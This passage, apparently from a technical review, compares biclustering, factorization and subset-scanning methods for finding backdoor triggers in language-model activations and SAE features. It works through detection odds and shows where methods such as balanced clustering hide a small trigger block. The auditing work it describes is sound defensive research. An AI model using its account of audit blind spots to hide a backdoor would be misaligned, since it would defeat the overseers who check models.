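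The algorithm starts from the whole matrix and repeatedly deletes the row or column with the largest average squared residue, until the score falls to a threshold δ. It then puts back any rows and columns that keep the score within δ. The whole example matrix scores 2.22. The algorithm first deletes unit A, which has the largest average squared residue, 3.95, and then unit B, with 4.72. These are the two trigger units, and they are deleted first because they vary the most. If δ is 0.1, four more deletions leave prompts 3, 4 and 6 with units C, D and F, a block in which six of the nine entries are zero. No row or column can then be put back without raising the score above δ.

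In a large matrix of SAE features, the silent blocks are far larger than the trigger's block. Suppose each of 16,384 features fires independently on 1% of prompts. Any 20 prompts then have about 13,400 silent features in common, which gives a perfect block of 268,000 entries, whereas the trigger's block has 600. Standardizing the columns doesn't help, because it turns the zeros in a column into another constant, which subtracting the column mean also removes.

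Neurons are rarely silent, but the residue also fails to detect a block whose entries are all raised by the same amount. The row means, the column means and the block mean rise by that amount too, so the residues stay the same. In the running example, every block of 20 prompts by 30 units, including the trigger's, has an expected score of about 0.92.

Work on gene-expression methods supports this. Prelić, Bleuler and colleagues, in *A Systematic Comparison and Evaluation of Biclustering Methods for Gene Expression Data*, found that when the planted blocks were constant, the largest biclusters from this algorithm consisted mainly of zeros. Its accuracy appeared to improve when they added noise, because the noise broke up the background of zeros. Serin and Vingron (2011), in *DeBi*, also describe its output as large biclusters containing unexpressed genes.

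The main setting is δ, which Shabalin and colleagues had to lower from 0.5 to 0.1 because the first bicluster otherwise included most of the genes and samples. To find more than one block, the algorithm overwrites each block it finds with random numbers. Later blocks then rarely reuse those entries, but if an early block overlaps the trigger's block, the overlapping part is lost. Deleting one row or column at a time and recomputing the residues would take around 4 × 10^12 operations on the running example. To reduce the computation on large matrices, Cheng and Church delete many rows or columns at once.

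### Bimax: all-ones blocks

Bimax, which Prelić and colleagues designed as a simple reference method, first applies a cutoff to turn the matrix into ones and zeros. It then lists every maximal block of ones, meaning every block that would include a zero if any other row or column were added.

At a cutoff of 2, the small matrix has four maximal blocks. One belongs to the trigger, one to the topic, and the other two exist only because unit F reaches 2 on prompt 3. At a cutoff of 5, only four of the trigger's six entries become ones: A and B on prompt 1, A on prompt 2, and B on prompt 3. They form three overlapping blocks of two entries each.

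Bimax lists the blocks by taking one row as a template and splitting the columns into those where the row has ones and those where it has zeros. It then sorts the rows by whether their ones fall in the first set of columns, the second or both. Rows with ones only in the first set have only zeros in the second, so Bimax discards that part of the matrix. It repeats this on the two remaining submatrices, with a rule that prevents it from reporting a block twice.

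Bimax's running time depends on how many maximal blocks exist. Prelić and colleagues tested random matrices with 6,000 rows and 5% ones. As the number of columns grew from 50 to 450, the number of maximal blocks rose from about 6,555 to 1.84 million, and the running time rose from under a second to about ten minutes. In the running example, a cutoff of 2 turns about 2.3% of the noise into ones. Any two prompts then share about eight units by chance, so nearly every one of the 50 million pairs forms a maximal block. The auditor therefore has to set a minimum block size as well as a cutoff. Bimax can apply the minimum size during the search.

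Bimax allows blocks to overlap freely, which becomes a problem when entries are missing. At a cutoff of 2, each entry of the trigger's block has an 84% chance of becoming a one, and the chance that all 600 do is about 10^-45, so the block breaks into fragments. For any five of its 30 units, about eight of the 20 triggered prompts have ones in all five. Noise would almost never produce a fragment that large, so the trigger is still visible. But there are 142,506 ways to choose five units from 30, so the auditor would have to merge a huge number of overlapping fragments. SAE features that miss some triggered prompts cause the same problem.

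Serin and Vingron's DeBi is a more practical way to search a matrix of ones and zeros. It first finds sets of genes that are active together in many samples, then adds or removes genes according to how strongly each is associated with those samples. On a matrix of 22,283 genes by 6,100 samples, slightly smaller than the running example, it took 3 hours and 45 minutes on a two-core computer with 2 gigabytes of memory.

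### SAMBA: heavy subgraphs

SAMBA, from *Discovering statistically significant biclusters in gene expression data* (Tanay, Sharan and Shamir, 2002), also starts from a cutoff, but it allows missing entries with a penalty. It represents the data as a graph with conditions on one side and genes on the other. An edge joins a gene to a condition if the gene's standardized level under that condition is above 1 or below −1. For activations, prompts replace conditions and units replace genes.

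Each edge inside a candidate block adds log(p_c/p) to the block's weight, and each missing edge adds log((1 − p_c)/(1 − p)), which is negative. p_c is the density of edges expected in a real bicluster, which Tanay and colleagues set to 0.9. p is the probability of that edge in a random graph where every gene and condition keeps its actual number of edges. An edge between a prompt and a unit that both have many edges therefore adds little weight. If p is 0.02, an edge adds 3.8 and a missing edge subtracts 2.3, so a block that is 84% full has a large positive weight.

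To find heavy blocks, SAMBA goes through the units one at a time. For each unit, it lists the small sets of prompts, typically four to six, that the unit has edges to, and adds the unit's weight to a running total for each set. The sets with the highest totals become starting points. SAMBA then adds or removes one prompt or unit at a time as long as this increases the block's weight. It discards any block that overlaps an earlier one by more than a chosen percentage, typically 30%.

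The basic search takes time proportional to n × 2^d, where n is the number of units and d is the largest number of edges on any unit. Tanay and colleagues therefore ignore genes with more than about 40 edges, and their program handled 15,000 genes and 500 conditions in a few minutes. Their cutoff of 1 would not work on the running example, where an ordinary unit would have about 3,200 edges. If the auditor raises the cutoff to 3 and counts only high values, an ordinary unit has about 13 edges and a trigger unit about 23.

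The limit on edges can still exclude important units. A neuron that responds to the trigger and also to some common subject will have far more than 40 edges, so the search will leave it out. Serin and Vingron also found that SAMBA isn't very accurate at recovering the conditions in a bicluster, which in an audit are the triggered prompts.

### ISA: alternating thresholds

ISA and LAS both start from a guess at either the triggered prompts or the trigger's units, then use each set in turn to improve the other.

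Bergmann, Ihmels and Barkai (2003), in *The Iterative Signature Algorithm for the analysis of large scale gene expression*, define a bicluster as two sets that select each other. Its prompts are exactly those with a high enough average over its units, and its units are exactly those with a high enough average over its prompts. ISA searches for such pairs as follows:

1. Make two copies of the matrix, one with standardized rows and one with standardized columns.
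2. Choose a starting set of units, usually at random.
3. Using the first copy, average each prompt over those units and keep the prompts whose averages are more than t_C standard deviations above the mean.
4. Using the second copy, average each unit over those prompts and keep the units that are more than t_G standard deviations above the mean.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the sets stop changing.

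Without the thresholds, this alternation reduces to singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a whole matrix.

The settings are the two thresholds and the number of starts. Higher thresholds give smaller, tighter blocks. Shabalin and colleagues used 2 for both thresholds, but in the running example that would admit about 230 clean prompts and 370 ordinary units by chance. Setting both to 3.5 would admit only about two prompts and four units by chance.

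ISA doesn't remove the blocks it finds, so blocks from different starts can share prompts and units. Prelić and colleagues found that heavy overlap reduced ISA's accuracy, because normalization then narrowed the gap between raised and ordinary values. On activations, the more likely failure is that most starts end at the same few large blocks, such as those for language or format, and none reaches the trigger's block. More starts make reaching it more likely, and each takes little compute because the amount needed grows only linearly with the numbers of prompts and units.

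### LAS: the k best rows and the l best columns

LAS replaces the thresholds with fixed numbers of prompts (k) and units (l). It picks l units at random, finds the k prompts with the largest sums over those units, then finds the l units with the largest sums over those prompts. It repeats the last two steps until neither set changes.

LAS can search the small matrix with k = 3 and l = 2, starting with units B and E. The sums over those units for prompts 1 to 6 are 6, 5, 5, 4, 2 and 4, so LAS keeps prompts 1 to 3. Over those prompts, the sums for units A to F are 15, 15, 1, 1, 1 and 3, so it keeps A and B. The prompt sums are now 11, 10, 9, 1, 1 and 1, so LAS keeps the same prompts and stops at the trigger's block, which has an average of 5. It never selects the silent block because that block's average is zero.

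If the search starts from units E and F instead, it selects prompts 4 to 6, then selects E and F again, and so stops at the topic's block, which has an average of 2.83. Shabalin and colleagues therefore repeat the search 1,000 times and keep the best result. They then subtract that block's average from its entries and search again. Here, subtracting 5 from the trigger's block leaves values between −1 and 1, so the next search finds the topic's block.

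Subtraction handles overlap better than overwriting with random numbers. If a topic raises an entry by 1 and the trigger raises it by another 3, subtracting the topic's average leaves the trigger's 3. But real topics raise some entries more than others, so subtracting one average leaves an uneven remainder that later searches may find again.

In the full procedure, LAS starts k and l at random values of up to half the number of rows and columns, respectively, then adjusts them to maximize a significance score that balances a block's size against its average. The user chooses only the number of restarts and when to stop. Shabalin and colleagues also shrink extreme values by replacing each entry x with sign(x) log(1 + |x|).

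Each search is short. Gamarnik and Li (2016), in *Finding a Large Submatrix of a Gaussian Random Matrix*, proved that for a fixed k, the number of steps a search takes on an n by n matrix of pure noise stays bounded as n grows. They also proved that the search typically ends at a k by k block whose average is about √(2 log n/k), while the best block's average is about 2√(log n/k). For n = 10,000 and k = 4, these averages are about 2.1 and 3.0. An auditor doesn't need the best block of noise, so this shortfall matters less than whether a search from any of the starting points finds the trigger.

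In the running example, random starts are unlikely to lead the search to the trigger's block. Thirty random units include a trigger unit about 5% of the time, and a single trigger unit adds 3 to a sum whose noise has a standard deviation of 5.5. Starting with half of all units brings in about 15 trigger units, which add 45, but the noise then has a standard deviation of 91. Shabalin and colleagues recovered planted blocks almost perfectly in 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, but those blocks covered about 2% of the rows and columns, while the trigger's block covers about 0.2%.

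Bhattacharya and Cui also object that random starts cover the search space poorly, so they start from individual genes instead. An auditor can similarly start one search from each prompt's 30 highest units. If the prompt is triggered, about 14 of those units belong to the trigger. The other triggered prompts have sums of about 42 over the 30 units, with a chance variation of 5.5, so they rank above all the clean prompts. Averaging over the triggered prompts then reveals all 30 trigger units. Twenty of the 10,000 starts will succeed, and all 10,000 together take around 20 billion additions, which is little work for a modern computer.

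The main danger on activations is that large topics hide the trigger. If a topic raises 2,000 units by half a standard deviation on 2,000 prompts, its total signal (the number of entries times the squared shift) is 1,000,000, while the trigger's is 5,400. If LAS can choose k and l freely, it will find many such topics first. Keeping k and l small makes it search for small, intense blocks instead.

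### Which to try first

Shabalin and colleagues ran all five algorithms on the same computer, using breast cancer data with 13,666 genes and 117 samples. The data matrix has about a hundredth as many entries as the one in the running example. The last column discounts overlap, so identical blocks count as one.

| Method | Main settings | Time | Blocks | Blocks after discounting overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
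| Cheng and Church | δ = 0.1 | under 10 minutes | 60 | 60.0 |
| Bimax | at least 10 genes and 5 samples | about 5 days | 1,977 | 42.9 |
| SAMBA | starting sets of 4 to 7 | under 10 minutes | 289 | 171.7 |
| ISA | both thresholds 2, 100 starts | about 30 minutes | 72 | 42.3 |
| LAS | 1,000 starts per block | 85 minutes | 60 | 48.6 |

The best first choice is LAS with one start per prompt and small fixed values of k and l. It looks for the pattern that a trigger should produce, tolerates missing entries and has few settings to get wrong. The auditor doesn't know the size of the trigger's block, but can try several values for both k and l, such as 10, 20 and 50. ISA, run from the same starts, is a good second choice because its thresholds let the block's size vary.

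For SAE features that are exactly zero on most prompts, SAMBA or DeBi is a useful check. Both depend on whether a feature fires rather than how strongly, so a few extreme values can't dominate the search. Bimax is practical only on a small, sparse matrix. Cheng and Church's algorithm is a poor choice for either kind of unit.

This ranking is based on arithmetic and gene-expression data, so an auditor should first test the search settings on the real activation matrix by adding 3 standard deviations to the activations of 30 random units on 20 random prompts. If the search can't find this planted block, it probably won't find a real trigger of the same size and strength.

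## Algorithms that divide or factor the whole matrix

The five algorithms above search for one block at a time. The algorithms in this section describe the whole matrix at once, either by dividing all the prompts and units into groups or by writing the matrix as a sum of simple patterns. Researchers have used several of them on neural networks. These algorithms are good at finding broad divisions, such as code versus prose, but most are poorly suited to finding a group as small as 20 prompts.

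### Spectral co-clustering

*Co-clustering documents and words using Bipartite Spectral Graph Partitioning* (Dhillon, 2001) introduced spectral co-clustering to group documents and words together. One test collection formed a table of 4,303 words by 3,893 documents, and such tables are typically almost 99% zeros. A matrix of SAE features looks much the same, with prompts in place of documents and features in place of words.

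Like SAMBA, the method treats the matrix as a graph with prompts and units as its nodes, but it uses the activation itself as the weight of each edge. Weights can't be negative, so an auditor has to convert neuron activations first, for instance to absolute values. The aim is to divide the nodes into two groups so that little weight crosses from one to the other. The total crossing weight is the cut. Minimizing the cut alone doesn't work, because putting every node in one group gives a cut of zero. Dhillon therefore minimizes the normalized cut:

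cut / (weight of group 1) + cut / (weight of group 2)

A group's weight is the sum of the edge weights at all its nodes. Splitting off a very small group usually gives a high normalized cut because the group's weight is small.

Finding the best division exactly is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast algorithm for it. The problem becomes easy if each node can have any number as its score, instead of one of two labels. A singular value decomposition then solves it:

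1. Divide each entry a_ij by √(r_i c_j), where r_i is the total of row i and c_j is the total of column j.
2. Compute the second pair of singular vectors, which holds one number for each prompt and one for each unit. (The first pair reflects only the row and column totals.)
3. Divide each number by the square root of its row or column total to get the scores.
4. Pool the scores of the prompts and the units, and split them into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each score to the cluster with the nearest average.

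In the solution, each prompt's score is proportional to the average score of the units, weighted by how active they are on that prompt. Each unit's score is proportional to a similar average over prompts. Prompts therefore get scores close to those of the units they activate. For k groups, Dhillon uses about log₂ k pairs of singular vectors, or four pairs for ten groups.

On the six-by-six matrix from the previous section, prompts 1 to 3 get scores of 0.44, 0.43 and 0.28, and prompts 4 to 6 get −0.71, −0.67 and −0.72. Units A to D get 0.44, 0.34, 0.58 and 0.60, while E and F get −0.78 and −0.59. The method correctly separates the triggered prompts from the topic. But it also groups the nearly silent units C and D with the trigger, because the only prompts that activate them happen to be triggered.

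This happens because every prompt and every unit has to join a group. That may be acceptable in medicine. For example, *Expression Patterns of Immune Genes Reveal Heterogeneous Subtypes of High-Risk Neuroblastoma* uses Dhillon's method to divide patients with a childhood cancer into subtypes, and it is reasonable to assume that every patient has one. But in an activation matrix, nearly all prompts are unrelated to the trigger.

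The normalized cut also works against small groups. Suppose each of 16,384 SAE features has the value 1 on a random 1% of 10,000 prompts and 0 elsewhere, and a trigger sets 30 of the features to 1 on 20 prompts. Each triggered prompt has about 164 other active features, and each trigger feature fires on about 100 other prompts. The group of 20 prompts and 30 features then has a total weight of about 7,460, of which about 6,260 connects it to the rest of the matrix, so its normalized cut is about 0.84. Suppose the prompts and features also split into equal halves, such as code and prose, with 80% of the activity inside the halves. That split has a normalized cut of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The trigger's group would have a lower normalized cut only if its features fired about eight times as strongly on the triggered prompts.

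Asking for more groups would help if the trigger's pattern appeared in one of the later singular vectors. In the running example this wouldn't help, because noise alone produces singular values about three times as large as the trigger block's.

Yuval Kluger and colleagues adapted the method to gene expression in 2003. Their version looks for a checkerboard, in which every group of rows has its own typical level on every group of columns. It rescales the rows and columns, keeps the singular vectors that come closest to a few flat steps, and clusters the rows and columns separately. The numbers of row groups and column groups can therefore differ. With two groups of prompts and three of units, the small matrix becomes a checkerboard with these averages:

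| | A, B | C, D | E, F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts 1 to 3 | 5.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Prompts 4 to 6 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 2.83 |

This gives the silent units their own group and describes the matrix better. But it still assigns each prompt to only one group, so a triggered question about geography can't be in both the trigger's group and the geography group.

### The plaid model

Factor methods remove that restriction by writing the matrix as a sum of terms. Each term multiplies a pattern over prompts, p, by a pattern over units, q, so it contributes p_i × q_j to the entry for prompt i and unit j. If p is nonzero only on triggered prompts and q is nonzero only on the trigger's units, the term is zero outside the trigger's block. A prompt can have nonzero values in several terms, so the geography term and the trigger term both contribute to the entries for the triggered geography question.

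The plaid model, which Laura Lazzeroni and Art Owen introduced for gene-expression data, builds the matrix from overlapping layers:

a_ij = μ_0 + Σ_k (μ_k + α_ik + β_jk) ρ_ik κ_jk + noise

Here ρ_ik is 1 if prompt i belongs to layer k and 0 otherwise, and κ_jk does the same for unit j. Inside a layer, the entries follow the additive pattern that Cheng and Church look for. But a plaid layer has to explain variation in the data, and a silent block of SAE features explains almost none, so the plaid search doesn't favor silent blocks the way Cheng and Church's method does. LAS uses a simplified plaid model with only the base level μ_k in each layer.

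The usual algorithm fits one layer at a time to whatever the earlier layers left unexplained. It stops when a new layer explains no more than a layer fitted to shuffled data.

*A systematic comparative evaluation of biclustering techniques* planted blocks of 25 by 25, 50 by 50 and 75 by 75, and found that block size made little difference to the plaid model's accuracy, provided the block's values were higher than those around it. The smallest block is about as large as the trigger's block in the running example. However, a block of a given size is much harder to find in a larger matrix, so this result is only mildly encouraging.

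A test on real gene-expression data from four human tissues is less encouraging. In *Context Specific and Differential Gene Co-expression Networks via Bayesian Biclustering*, the plaid algorithm started with 300 biclusters and ended with four, each containing samples from a single tissue, so it found little beyond the most obvious division in the data. The corresponding result on activations would be a few biclusters for large categories such as code and foreign languages.

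### FABIA and nonnegative factorization

Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues published FABIA, short for Factor Analysis for Bicluster Acquisition, in 2010. As *Integrated Analysis of DNA Methylation and Biochemical/Metabolic Parameter* explains, it models the matrix as

X = Σ_k λ_k z_kᵀ + noise

where λ_k has one number per gene and z_k has one number per sample. FABIA assumes that both vectors are sparse, meaning that most of their numbers are zero or close to it. Membership is a matter of degree, unlike in the plaid model. *Furby*, which presents a tool for displaying such results, describes the numbers as degrees of membership, with zero for a row or column outside the bicluster.

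FABIA also assumes that signals have heavy tails, meaning that a factor is usually near zero and occasionally large. This describes a trigger well, since its z would be near zero on 9,980 prompts and large on 20. FABIA can rank its biclusters by how much information each one contains, which gives the auditor an order for inspecting them.

FABIA's main weakness is that the user has to choose the number of factors. On the four-tissue data, *Context Specific and Differential Gene Co-expression Networks* found that FABIA separated the tissues when set to find four biclusters. With larger numbers the separation got worse, and with 20 no bicluster matched a tissue. A varied set of prompts might contain hundreds of topics, and the auditor doesn't know how many.

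Two later methods, BicMix and SSLB, allow some factors to be dense and others sparse. According to *Comparison of sparse biclustering algorithms for gene expression datasets*, the paper that introduced SSLB reported much better sparsity and accuracy for both than for FABIA. Dense factors would be useful on activations because properties such as prompt length shift thousands of units at once. A dense factor can represent that shift, whereas a method with only sparse factors has to split it across many of them.

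Nonnegative matrix factorization requires every number in the patterns over inputs and the patterns over units to be zero or positive. The terms therefore can't cancel one another, which tends to produce recognizable parts. This method suits SAE features, whose activations are never negative. Semi-nonnegative factorization suits neurons better because it allows negative numbers in the patterns over units, though not in the patterns over inputs.

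### How FABIA compares with a sparse autoencoder

An SAE also writes activations as a sum of products. As Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, set out, its decoder reconstructs an activation vector x as

x̂ = Σ_k f_k d_k + b

where f_k is the activation of feature k, d_k is that feature's fixed direction and b is a constant. For a whole set of prompts, feature k contributes the list of its activations multiplied by d_k, which has the same form as one of FABIA's terms.

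The main difference between FABIA and an SAE is that FABIA makes both patterns sparse, so each factor selects a small set of inputs and a small set of units. An SAE feature is also active on few inputs, but its direction d_k can involve every neuron, so it may not select a small set of units as a bicluster would.

An SAE's encoder is a fixed function that computes feature activations for any new prompt in a single step, whereas FABIA estimates its factors by fitting a statistical model to the matrix. Fitting is slower, but the factors depend on the prompts that the auditor collected, so FABIA can in principle form a factor for a trigger that was missing from the SAE's training data.

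SAEs and FABIA also differ in scale. The SAE that Li and colleagues studied has about 16,000 features for activation vectors with 2,304 coordinates, while the FABIA analyses of the tissue data used 20 factors or fewer. With so few factors, all of them could easily end up representing common topics.

An auditor can combine the two methods by using SAE features as the columns of the matrix and running FABIA on it. The SAE finds the directions, and FABIA then looks for small groups of features that fire together on a few prompts.

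Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) compared matrix factorization directly with SAEs in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*. They recorded neuron activations in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small on many tokens of text, and factored the data from each layer into 100 to 400 features. Their algorithm alternates between updating the neuron patterns and the token patterns. To limit each feature to a small group of neurons, it keeps only the largest few percent of the values in each neuron pattern and sets the rest to zero. Each feature is close to a bicluster, pairing those neurons with a list of the tokens that express it.

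To test the features, Shafran and colleagues had a language model describe each one and write sentences that did or didn't fit the description. More than three quarters of the features responded more strongly to the sentences that fit. This result was about as good as that of published SAEs trained on far more text, and better than that of SAEs of the same size trained on the same text, though the researchers think more tuning might improve the small SAEs. Factorization also consistently outperformed the SAEs when the researchers amplified features to steer the model's writing toward a concept.

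They also found that related features share neurons. In GPT-2, the seven days of the week have a common core of neurons, and each day also has some of its own. Amplifying the core raised the model's scores for all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to Monday raised the score for "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered the scores for the other six days. A trigger could similarly share most of its neurons with an ordinary function, such as writing French, and have a few of its own. Unlike methods that put each neuron in a single group, factor methods can represent that overlap.

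None of these tests involved a backdoor or a rare behavior. Shafran and colleagues also tried fewer than 500 features and left open whether the method works with thousands. A factorization with 100 features is unlikely to use one for 20 prompts out of 10,000, since using it for almost any common topic would reduce the total error more.

### Early uses on neural networks

*Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) used biclustering to bundle connections between neurons, making diagrams of image networks tidier. It didn't group inputs with units.

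A year later, *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ming, Cao and colleagues, 2017) did group them. Its tool, RNNVis, analyzes recurrent networks, an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time and keeps its memory in hidden units. RNNVis averages the change in each hidden unit over all occurrences of each word. It then divides the resulting table of words by hidden units with spectral co-clustering.

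In a network with 200 hidden units per layer and ten clusters, one cluster contained prepositions such as "with", "for" and "by", and another contained modal verbs such as "would" and "could". In a smaller network that classified restaurant reviews, two clusters separated positive from negative words. An expert noticed that strongly negative words such as "worst" were missing from the display, and traced their absence to training data with about three positive reviews for every negative one. After the researchers balanced the data and retrained the network, its test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9%.

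This audit succeeded, but the expert already knew which words to expect. A table of words can help with finding triggers because each word gets one row however often it occurs, so a rare trigger word has the same weight as "the". But a single row doesn't form a block, and a table of words can't represent a trigger that depends on a phrase or on the meaning of a whole prompt. Ming and colleagues also name the speed and quality of co-clustering as a bottleneck in their tool.

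### One module for every neuron

*Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent work on a full language model. They studied three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Their 8,400 prompts were split equally among seven categories, such as coding, translation and ethics. They used 7,000 prompts to find the modules and 1,400 for testing. Each matrix entry is a neuron's average absolute activation over a prompt's tokens, standardized for each neuron.

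Their method divides the matrix into K modules, and every neuron and every prompt belongs to exactly one. If module k contains the neurons U_k and the prompts S_k, the method maximizes the product of two quantities:

- ξ, the average of all the entries that lie inside a module;
- B = K / Σ_k 1/(|U_k| |S_k|), the balance score, where |U_k| |S_k| is the number of entries in module k.

B is the harmonic mean of the module sizes, so small modules lower it sharply. Yu and colleagues added it because maximizing ξ alone can produce one huge module and many tiny ones.

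The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering of the prompts and neurons. It goes through the neurons one by one and moves each to the module that gives the highest value of ξ × B. Then it does the same for the prompts. It repeats both steps until no neuron or prompt moves in a full round.

To test the modules, the researchers averaged each prompt's activations over the neurons in each module and trained a simple classifier to predict the prompt's category from those K averages. Random guessing would be right one time in seven. The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter model with 15 modules and a logistic regression classifier.

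| Method | ξ × B, in millions | Accuracy on test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 13.8 | 0.824 |
| K-means | 2.0 | 0.791 |
| Mini-batch k-means | 2.0 | 0.784 |
| Agglomerative clustering | 0.3 | 0.765 |
| Spectral co-clustering | 7.7 | 0.749 |
| Spectral clustering | 1.0 | 0.713 |

The new method beats spectral co-clustering by more than seven percentage points, but plain k-means by only about three. Its lead on ξ × B is less informative because it maximizes that quantity. A high ξ × B doesn't guarantee useful modules either, since spectral co-clustering has the second-highest value and the second-lowest accuracy.

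Some of the modules reflect the form of a prompt more than its subject. When the researchers asked for five modules, a language model summarized one as short, direct queries and another as text in languages other than English. Other modules covered creative writing and competitive programming. An auditor searching for a trigger would want to look beyond these large, obvious blocks.

The balance score B makes it practically impossible for this method to isolate a rare trigger. B can't exceed K times the size of the smallest module, because that module alone contributes 1/size to the sum in the denominator. If one of ten modules were a trigger block of 20 prompts by 30 neurons, B could be at most 10 × 600 = 6,000. For the 7-billion-parameter model with ten modules, Yu and colleagues report a B of 35.9 million and a ξ of 0.70. To reach the same product of B and ξ with the trigger in its own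 module, ξ would have to be about 4,200 standard deviations.

Removing the balance score wouldn't solve the problem, because ξ averages over the entries of all modules together. Modules like those in the study have around 370 million entries in total, so the trigger's 600 would hardly affect the result.

Exclusive membership is another obstacle, because a triggered prompt also has an ordinary topic but can join only one module. It will join its topic's module, since the topic contributes far more to the prompt's total than the trigger does. The 7-billion-parameter model has about 530,000 neurons, so a typical module out of ten has 53,000. If a topic raises those by 0.7 on average, it adds about 37,000 to the total, whereas a trigger that raises 30 neurons by 3 adds 90.

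Yu and colleagues present exclusive membership as a simplification for finding each neuron's main function, and it may be reasonable for broad functions. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for each of 46 tasks in six models. Tasks from the same domain, such as two kinds of formal reasoning, shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. But even 3.0% is dozens of times the overlap between randomly chosen sets of that size. So some neurons serve several domains, and assigning each to one module would hide part of what they do.

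### SAE features that fire together

Another approach is to cluster only the units, by how often they are active together. Li and colleagues did this for SAE features in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. They divided text from 50,000 documents into blocks of 256 tokens and counted how often each pair of features fired in the same block. They then converted the counts into similarity scores and grouped the features by spectral clustering.

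With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group mostly split into short messages and dialogue, and scientific papers. Features in the same group also tended to have much more similar directions than chance would explain, so the groups are real, but they are much too large to reveal a trigger.

The pairwise scores underlying them are more promising. The phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, best predicted the features' directions. In the earlier example, each SAE feature fires on 1% of 10,000 prompts, and 30 features also fire on all 20 triggered prompts. Two ordinary features fire together on about one prompt. Two trigger features fire together on about 21, which gives a phi coefficient of about 0.16, compared with chance variation of about 0.01. An overlap that large would almost certainly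 not occur by chance in any of the 134 million pairs of features.

An auditor could therefore keep the table of pairwise scores but look for small, tightly connected groups instead of dividing all the features into a few large ones. This works less well if the features are unreliable. If each trigger feature failed to fire on half of the triggered prompts, a pair would fire together on only about six, and tens of thousands of ordinary pairs would fire together that often by chance. The auditor would then have to look for larger groups of features that are all linked to one another, but ordinary topics would produce many such groups too.

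### Removing ordinary topics first

Whole-matrix methods may be most useful in an audit for removing large topics before a search for small blocks. In the gene-expression study with four tissues, the researchers similarly removed five principal components, the broadest patterns of variation, from each tissue's data before running most of the biclustering methods.

A singular value decomposition can find and subtract a pattern as large as the topic in the previous section, which raises 2,000 units on 2,000 prompts. If the trigger's units have no special connection to the topic, the subtraction removes far less than 1% of the signal in the trigger's block, and LAS or ISA can then search the remainder.

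The loss would be greater if the trigger acted mostly through units that also serve a common function. For example, removing the pattern for French text could also remove much of the Latin trigger's effect in Gaperon-8B. An auditor should therefore run the search before and after removing the broad patterns, and repeat the planted-block test each time.

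## Scanning for groups that depart from reference data

The algorithms above search a single matrix and have no separate standard of what is normal. Subset scanning uses reference data as that standard. These are inputs that the auditor assumes are free of the hidden behavior, and the method searches for a group of test inputs and a group of units that are jointly unusual compared with them. Its early applications included disease surveillance and customs inspection. McFowland, Speakman and Neill (2013), in *Fast Generalized Subset Scan for Anomalous Pattern Detection*, give the example of smugglers who hollow out pineapples and fill them with drugs. Each shipment is only slightly too heavy, so an inspector checking them one at a time may miss them all, but a group of heavy pineapple shipments from the same country is suspicious.

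### Turning activations into p-values

The scan replaces each activation with its rank among the reference values of the same unit. With B reference prompts, the empirical p-value of prompt i on unit j is

p_ij = (1 + number of reference values of unit j that are at least a_ij) / (B + 1)

For example, if 49 of 9,999 reference values are at least as high as the activation, p is 50/10,000, or 0.005. When the test prompts resemble the reference prompts, each unit's p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 5% fall below 0.05, whatever the shape of the unit's activation distribution. If a trigger raises a unit's activation, that unit's p-values on triggered prompts move toward zero.

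P-values, like the ranks suggested earlier as an alternative to standardizing, keep a few extreme activations from dominating the search, but they also hide how extreme those activations are.

SAE features are zero on most prompts, so they produce many ties. Akumu, Cintas and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Representation of the Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the formula above biases tied p-values upward. If a feature fires on 1% of clean prompts, every zero gets a p-value of 1, so only about 1% of the feature's p-values can fall below 0.05, while the score is calculated against an expected 5%. McFowland and colleagues instead give each tied value a range of p-values, which is about 0.01 to 1 for the zeros in this example, and count the fraction of the range that lies below the cutoff.

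### Scoring a block

A block of prompts and units contains N p-values, of which N_α lie below a chosen level α. If nothing unusual is going on, N_α should be about αN. The Higher Criticism score measures the excess in standard deviations:

HC = (N_α − αN) / √(Nα(1 − α))

The trigger's block in the running example has 20 × 30 = 600 entries. At α = 0.05, about 30 of them would have small p-values by chance, with a standard deviation of √28.5, or 5.3. An entry's p-value is small if the entry is more than 1.645 standard deviations above the unit's mean, and a shift of 3 standard deviations puts 91% of the entries above that threshold. The block therefore has about 547 small p-values and a score of about 97.

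Lowering α to 0.001 raises this block's score to about 359. The cutoff is then 3.09, which 46% of the raised entries exceed, giving 278 small p-values where 0.6 would be expected by chance. The scan tries many values of α and keeps the highest score, so it can detect either a few extreme activations or many slightly unusual ones.

Small values of α require a lot of reference data. With 1,000 reference prompts, a p-value below 0.001 means the activation exceeds the unit's highest reference value. That maximum varies a lot by chance, and a unit whose maximum happens to be low will seem unusual on many ordinary prompts. With 10,000 reference prompts, the cutoff is roughly the tenth-highest value, which is much more stable.

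### Replacing a search over subsets with a sort

The running example has 2^10,000 possible sets of prompts. For a fixed set of units and a fixed α, the linear-time subset scanning property reduces the number of sets to check to 10,000.

For each prompt, the scan counts the chosen units on which the p-value is below α. All sets of k prompts contain the same number of entries, N, so their scores depend only on the total count. Swapping a prompt in the set for one outside it with a higher count raises the score, so the best set of k prompts is the k with the highest counts. The scan therefore only needs to sort the prompts by count once and score the top one, the top two, and so on. The same argument applies to units when the prompts are fixed.

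The full search alternates between the two sorts:

1. Choose α and a starting set of units.
2. Sort the prompts by their counts over those units, and keep the top group with the highest score.
3. Sort the units by their counts over those prompts, and again keep the top group with the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the score stops rising.
5. Start again from other sets of units and other values of α, and keep the best block.

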